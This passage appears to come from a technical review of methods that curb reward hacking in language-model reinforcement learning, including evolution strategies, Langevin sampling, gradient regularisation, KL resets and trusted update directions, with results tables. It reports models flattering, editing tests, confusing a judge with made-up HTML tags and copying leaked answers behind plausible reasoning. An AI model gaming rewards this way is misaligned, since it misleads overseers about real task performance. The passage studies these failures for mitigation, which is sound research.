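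The second objection needs a correction for z-scores. If one copy out of N scores far above the rest and the others tie, its z-score is √(N − 1), however large its reward. With 30 copies that is 5.4, and at α = σ/2 the weights move about 9% of the way toward the lucky copy. Whether the hack then spreads depends on its shape:

- If it works only very close to that copy's exact weights, new copies will almost certainly miss it. Two random copies of a 7-billion-weight model lie about 118 units apart at σ = 0.001, and after the update the typical distance from a new copy to the lucky one is still about 113.
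- If it appears whenever the weights move more than 2σ in one particular direction, 2.3% of copies will show it, and a batch of 30 has an even chance of including at least one. A single update toward such a copy raises the share to about 3.7%, and the next updates can raise it further.

So ES resists hacks that depend on a precise setting of many weights, but it protects much less against hacks that a general shift in behaviour can produce, such as flattery or a habit of editing the tests.

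ES does not necessarily end on a plateau, either. Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and found that, later in training, nearly all the perturbed copies scored below the central model, even as the central model kept improving. Noise of this size hardly changed the average score before training, but by update 500 it lowered the score by several standard deviations.

This is possible because ES compares the copies only with one another. In billions of dimensions, they all lie at almost the same distance from the centre, so the noise lowers their rewards by similar amounts, and subtracting the mean removes this shared loss. For a quadratic reward, the cancellation is exact because smoothing lowers the whole surface by a constant. ES then moves toward the same maximum as gradient ascent. With several peaks, the noise can still influence which one ES climbs, since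 smoothing lowers sharper peaks more. But training can still end on a peak that is narrow compared with the noise.

Testing the claim about broad solutions directly would take fairly little compute. Researchers could add random noise to the weights of a model that has learned to hack and of one that solves the same tasks without hacking, then see which model's reward falls faster. None of these studies made that comparison.

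### What Langevin training of the weights would require

Langevin training would add a pull toward the pretrained weights and sample from a fixed distribution. If the Gaussian prior has a width of s = 0.001 for each of a billion weights, a typical sample lies s√d ≈ 32 units from the pretrained model, almost all of it in random directions. The model has to work at that distance, and the ES results suggest that it can. A 7-billion-weight copy perturbed with σ = 0.001 lies about 84 units from the unperturbed model, and at the start of training such copies did about as well on average as the original on the two puzzles that Dailey and colleagues tested.

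Getting the model to learn anything under so narrow a prior is harder. In Hoy and colleagues' Countdown run, the average pull of each ES update was at most α. Over 100 updates, the systematic part of the movement was therefore at most 0.075 of the 87 units, yet accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1%. Moving the centre of the distribution by 0.075 adds 0.075²/(2s²) ≈ 2,800 nats of divergence from the prior. A gain of 0.55 in reward outweighs β times that divergence only if β is below about 0.0002. This is a rough estimate, since a shorter route to the same accuracy may exist. But at such a β, an advantage of 0.01 in proxy reward multiplies the probability of a setting of the weights by e⁵⁰. The sampler would then avoid a hack only if the hack occupied a correspondingly smaller volume of weight space, and nobody knows whether real hacks do. Widening the prior to 0.01 reduces the divergence to 28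 nats but puts a typical sample 316 units away.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, faced a similar dilemma with Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They used Langevin sampling, the standard tool for studying the shape of the loss around trained weights. The usual pull toward the trained weights let the sampler move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the prior.

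Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, found that gradient errors in language model fine-tuning are sometimes extremely large. Ordinary training clips large gradients, but clipping the gradient without adjusting the injected noise can change the distribution that a Langevin sampler converges to. Their method controls the errors differently and has a proof of convergence. However, the measure used in that proof can indicate convergence even when the sampler spends the wrong proportion of its time in each of several well-separated regions. If hacked and honest solutions lie in separate regions, those proportions determine how often the sampler lands on a hack.

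Sahin and colleagues fine-tuned language models with Langevin updates, but they trained only LoRA adapters and measured accuracy and how well the models estimated their own uncertainty. Other work uses Langevin sampling of weights as a measurement tool. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, with a pull toward the trained weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to the weights of reinforcement learning policies, with a Gaussian prior.

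No published experiment appears to have trained the weights of a language or image generator with Langevin updates and tested the model for reward hacking. The closest evidence is the short-answer experiment by Qiu and colleagues, which used a different algorithm, no prior and two training prompts.

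## Gradient regularisation and moving references compared with a fixed KL penalty

Gradient regularisation penalises steep reward directly, whereas noise in the weights favours broad reward peaks only indirectly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compare gradient regularisation with a fixed KL penalty and with a KL penalty whose reference model moves. They aim to keep the model in regions where the proxy reward is accurate, however far those are from the starting model.

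### From flat maxima to an accurate proxy

Let J(θ) be the average proxy reward of a generator with weights θ. Gradient regularisation maximises

J(θ) − (γ/2)‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of J and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument begins with the claim that this penalty favours flat maxima. The penalty makes sharp peaks harder to reach and harder to stay on, although the highest point of J remains the highest because the gradient is zero at the top of every peak. At the foot of a spike, where the slope is getting steeper, the penalty slows the ascent or reverses it. On a peak with curvature h, plain gradient ascent with step size η overshoots by more at each step if ηh exceeds 2, whereas with the penalty this happens if ηh(1 + γh) exceeds 2. For η = 0.1, raising γ from 0 to 1 lowers the sharpest curvature on which training can settle from 20 to 4.

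To extend the argument from weights to outputs, Ackermann and colleagues assume that each output is a point in a continuous space, drawn from a Gaussian with a fixed spread and a mean that depends on the weights. A small change in the weights therefore shifts the mean output. If no small change in the weights loses much reward, small shifts in the output should not lose much either. If the slope of the proxy reward also changes gradually, two similar outputs will rarely get very different scores. The proof is weaker than this summary, because it gives only an upper limit on the size of the safe shifts. Flatness in the weights is also weak evidence about output changes that the weights can hardly produce.

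The last step assumes that the true reward is smooth, so that two outputs at most δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy separates such a pair by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. The paper measures the error with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer one output to another with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the difference in reward. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the proxy gave to the actual preference. If a share P of sampled pairs are this close together and this far apart in score, the proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

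2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P.

With Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022 nats.

### Flat regions that are wrong

Text is not continuous, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires a measure of distance between texts, ideally one based on meaning. They also say that the true reward in mathematics may not be smooth. For example, "The answer is 41" and "The answer is 42" are similar sentences, but a good proxy should score them very differently.

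Although sharp differences imply an inaccurate proxy, a proxy without them can also be inaccurate. The researchers admit that their method could favour a flat but wrong maximum and even cause reward hacking, in which case the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) would be a misleading guide. They say they know of no proxy rewards like this, but such rewards seem easy to find, since flattery and the test-cheating programs described earlier can be written in many ways and still score highly.

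A constant slope is also a problem for gradient regularisation. In the earlier example of a generator with one weight, the proxy reward rises at the same rate everywhere, so the gradient penalty is constant and does not slow training. A KL penalty can stop that generator at its best point.

A conference listing gave the paper's title as *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The published version uses "Mitigates" instead of "Prevents", which is a fairer description.

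### The finite-difference update

Differentiating the penalty exactly requires second derivatives of J, which are expensive for a large network. The researchers estimate the result from two ordinary gradients. They compute the gradient g at the current weights, move the weights a short way downhill to θ − εg, and compute a second gradient g′ there. They then restore the weights and apply

θ ← θ + η[g + (γ/ε)(g′ − g)].

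Where the slope is steady, g′ equals g and the update is an ordinary one. Where the slope changes quickly, the correction is large.

All the experiments used ε = 0.001. In the mathematics experiments γ was also 0.001, so g cancels and only g′ remains. The resulting update is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an established method that updates the weights with the gradient from a nearby, worse point. Computing the second gradient adds little time. In one experiment, it lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

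To save time, the implementation computes both gradients from the same responses, although the shifted weights would produce a slightly different mix. In a test with one run per setting, this shortcut, which departs slightly from the theory, won 58.4% of comparisons at its best γ, compared with 54.6% for reweighting the responses to correct the mix and 53.0% for generating new ones.

### Moving the reference model

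A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model, and the KL penalty then measures distance from that copy. If training reaches the optimum in every round, each reset multiplies the distribution by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(k·r(y)/β).

Training for k rounds with a KL penalty of β, resetting the reference to the current policy after each round, has the same optimum as training against a fixed reference with a penalty of β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.06. Resets therefore do not cap the policy's total distance from the original reference.

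NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for a long time at β = 0.0001, resetting the reference when validation scores fell or stalled. The paper's reason for the resets is that the KL term comes to dominate the loss, which makes the updates smaller. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored averages, so the results do not isolate the effect of the new reference.

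Another explanation, from Ackermann and colleagues, is that ordinary gradient training is already slightly biased toward regions with small gradients, and resets let a model repeat the late phase of training, where they expect this bias to matter most. They therefore reset every 200 steps, which left time for training to continue after the reward had levelled off. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and then fell. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward under 32 random changes to the weights, fell with it, as did the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current outputs.

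No fixed β worked as well as resets, and neither did a schedule that lowered β to β/k in round k, so the size of the KL term was not the whole problem. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. This suggests the resets prevented some hacking and did not just limit how far training went.

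The cause is less certain. The gradient shrinks as training approaches any maximum, sharp or flat, so the fall in its norm is weak evidence by itself. The researchers also suggest that the schedule did worse because only resets keep the policy close to the good region found in the previous round. That explanation relies on distance, but from a recent model rather than the original one.

### Summaries and chat answers

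The summarisation experiments used Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold judge. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries to train each proxy. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary. The researchers tuned β for each method. For Pythia 1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

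| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed KL penalty | GRPO, KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four GRPO models a great deal but required many more gradient steps. They made little difference to DPO. The researchers suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model, and so no sharp reward peaks to avoid.

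The next experiment tested gradient regularisation without a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the results. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts. For the fixed KL penalty, they tried β from 0.03 to 0.15 on the two smaller models, and 0.05 and 0.1 on the largest.

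| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The fixed KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 8.6 points on the largest model, whereas Gao and colleagues had found the two equivalent. Gradient regularisation added another 6.4 points. Every run stopped early, so a better stopping point is unlikely to explain these differences. However, these figures would not reveal a bias in GPT-4.1 Nano, because it would have affected both the training data and the verdicts.

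The researchers repeated the whole process, including reward model training, three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularisation beat the fixed KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Scores varied far more between repetitions, with the KL penalty's ranging from 25.1% to 38.5%. Resets scored highest in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, at 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient regularisation.

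### Over-learned formats and a fooled judge

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Rules gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting, such as correct tags and an integer answer. In a second version, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge replaced the correctness rule. It was given the right answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems, and the figures for the trained 0.5B models are averages of three runs.

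| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Under the rule, the unpenalised small model concentrated on the formatting points at the expense of correct answers. With gradient regularisation, the model formatted its answers slightly worse but got more of them right. The reward weights were probably part of the problem, since more points were available for format than for correctness.

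The judge was much easier to exploit. Without a penalty, the small model learned to confuse it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the gradient norm increased as the hacking began. Both penalties restrained the hacking, but gradient regularisation left the models far more accurate. With this regularisation, an 84-minute run using the 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched the result of an unpenalised 88-minute run using a 4-billion-parameter judge.

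The KL penalty might have performed better with a different setup. The researchers did not tune β or γ for these tasks, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation. They also put the KL estimate in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator penalises the reversed divergence.

A test on MATH, a harder set of problems, had no KL baseline. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% accuracy with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without it. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Ackermann and colleagues call this focus on easy problems a form of reward hacking. The pattern looks more like unstable learning, because wrong answers to hard problems also lower the proxy reward.

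Flatness can also change how a model divides probability among answers with the same reward. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained reasoning models with SAM and no KL penalty. The models became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, without losing accuracy on single attempts. In their analysis, GRPO shifts probability from rarer correct answers to those that are already likely, and SAM slows this shift. They did not test reward hacking, but their analysis defines a correct answer as one the verifier accepts, so SAM would also protect rare hacks that pass the verifier.

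### Keeping updates in a trusted direction

Gradient regularisation depends on how steep the reward is, not on the direction in which the weights move. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that this direction matters. They build on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which found that one dominant component of the weight changes accounts for over 99% of the reasoning gains and grows linearly during training.

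Deng and colleagues used a test from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), in which each mathematics problem comes with its correct answer disguised as a problem ID. A model can copy the answer and write plausible reasoning around it. Deng and colleagues compared the dominant direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80. The average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.8 in a clean run. In a run that hacked, the average was about 0.2 lower, and some layers had values below 0.1.

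Their method first trains the model for a few steps on clean, supervised examples. For each weight matrix, it splits the resulting change into components and keeps the K largest. Component i adds one pattern uᵢ to the layer's output and has size σᵢ. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces the matrix's gradient G with

Σ αᵢuᵢuᵢᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ.

This removes any part of the gradient outside the trusted output patterns, but the weights can still move any distance along them. The effect is similar to LoRA with the matrix B fixed in advance.

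The table shows the true reward of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, measured without the leaked answers. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Training | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
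| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, far too weak to stop a trick that earns an extra point. The results therefore show that a very weak KL penalty fails, but they don't show whether a well-tuned one would. Gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse. Copying the leaked answer works on every problem and does not depend on exact wording, so it may be the kind of flat, wrong maximum that the method cannot avoid.

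Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a true reward of 0.505, only 3.6 points below the best peak in the table. The main benefit of trusted directions is that the true reward stayed high after its peak, which helps developers who cannot tell when to stop. But the K = 5 and K = 10 versions resisted the hack only until about step 200. With the reported batch sizes, two epochs probably take about 190 steps, so the table ends just before that point. The K = 1 version had not reached the same level of hacking after 400 steps. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

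### Whether distance is the right thing to limit

In the leaked-answer test, Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model rose in much the same way whether or not a model hacked. A limit on this divergence would therefore have restrained honest learning about as much as hacking.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, computed the gradient that would make each response more likely, then grouped the responses by the gradient's direction, ignoring its length. This separated hacked from honest responses better than a judge model that read the reasoning. The gradient's length did not clearly differ between hacked and honest responses. Ackermann and colleagues measured the gradient of the reward over whole batches, so the findings do not contradict each other, but a small gradient does not guarantee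 that a particular response is honest.

*Wrong the Same Way* suggests why a hack might change the direction of training. In its small model, when every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the gradients favouring that answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 across problems, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. A hack that works on every problem gets similar gradients from each of them, while honest solutions need different changes to the model.

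*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method based only on the model and its verifier can guarantee fewer hacks without sometimes making correct answers rarer. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers and only one is correct. The training record would be identical if the other were the correct one, so an update that suppresses the hack in one case suppresses the correct answer in the other. This applies to KL penalties, resets and gradient regularisation. Each can work only where its assumption holds, such as a trustworthy reference model or a smooth true reward.

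Trusted directions avoid this limit because the clean examples supply extra information about correctness. That also makes the comparison with the other methods uneven, so a fairer test would give every method the same examples, for instance by fine-tuning the KL penalty's reference model on them first. Clean data alone can help a great deal. In experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues, a model trained without leaked answers reached 48.4% true accuracy, compared with 5.7% for one trained with them. Stopping the second model's training early and fine-tuning it on responses that their method judged honest recovered 37.1%.

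A KL penalty limits distance from the reference, so it can stop a generator on a steady slope or a broad, false plateau if β is large enough. Gradient regularisation favours flatness and does not offer this protection. The two constraints address different failures and could work together, but neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues reports a run that combines gradient regularisation with a KL penalty strong enough to matter.
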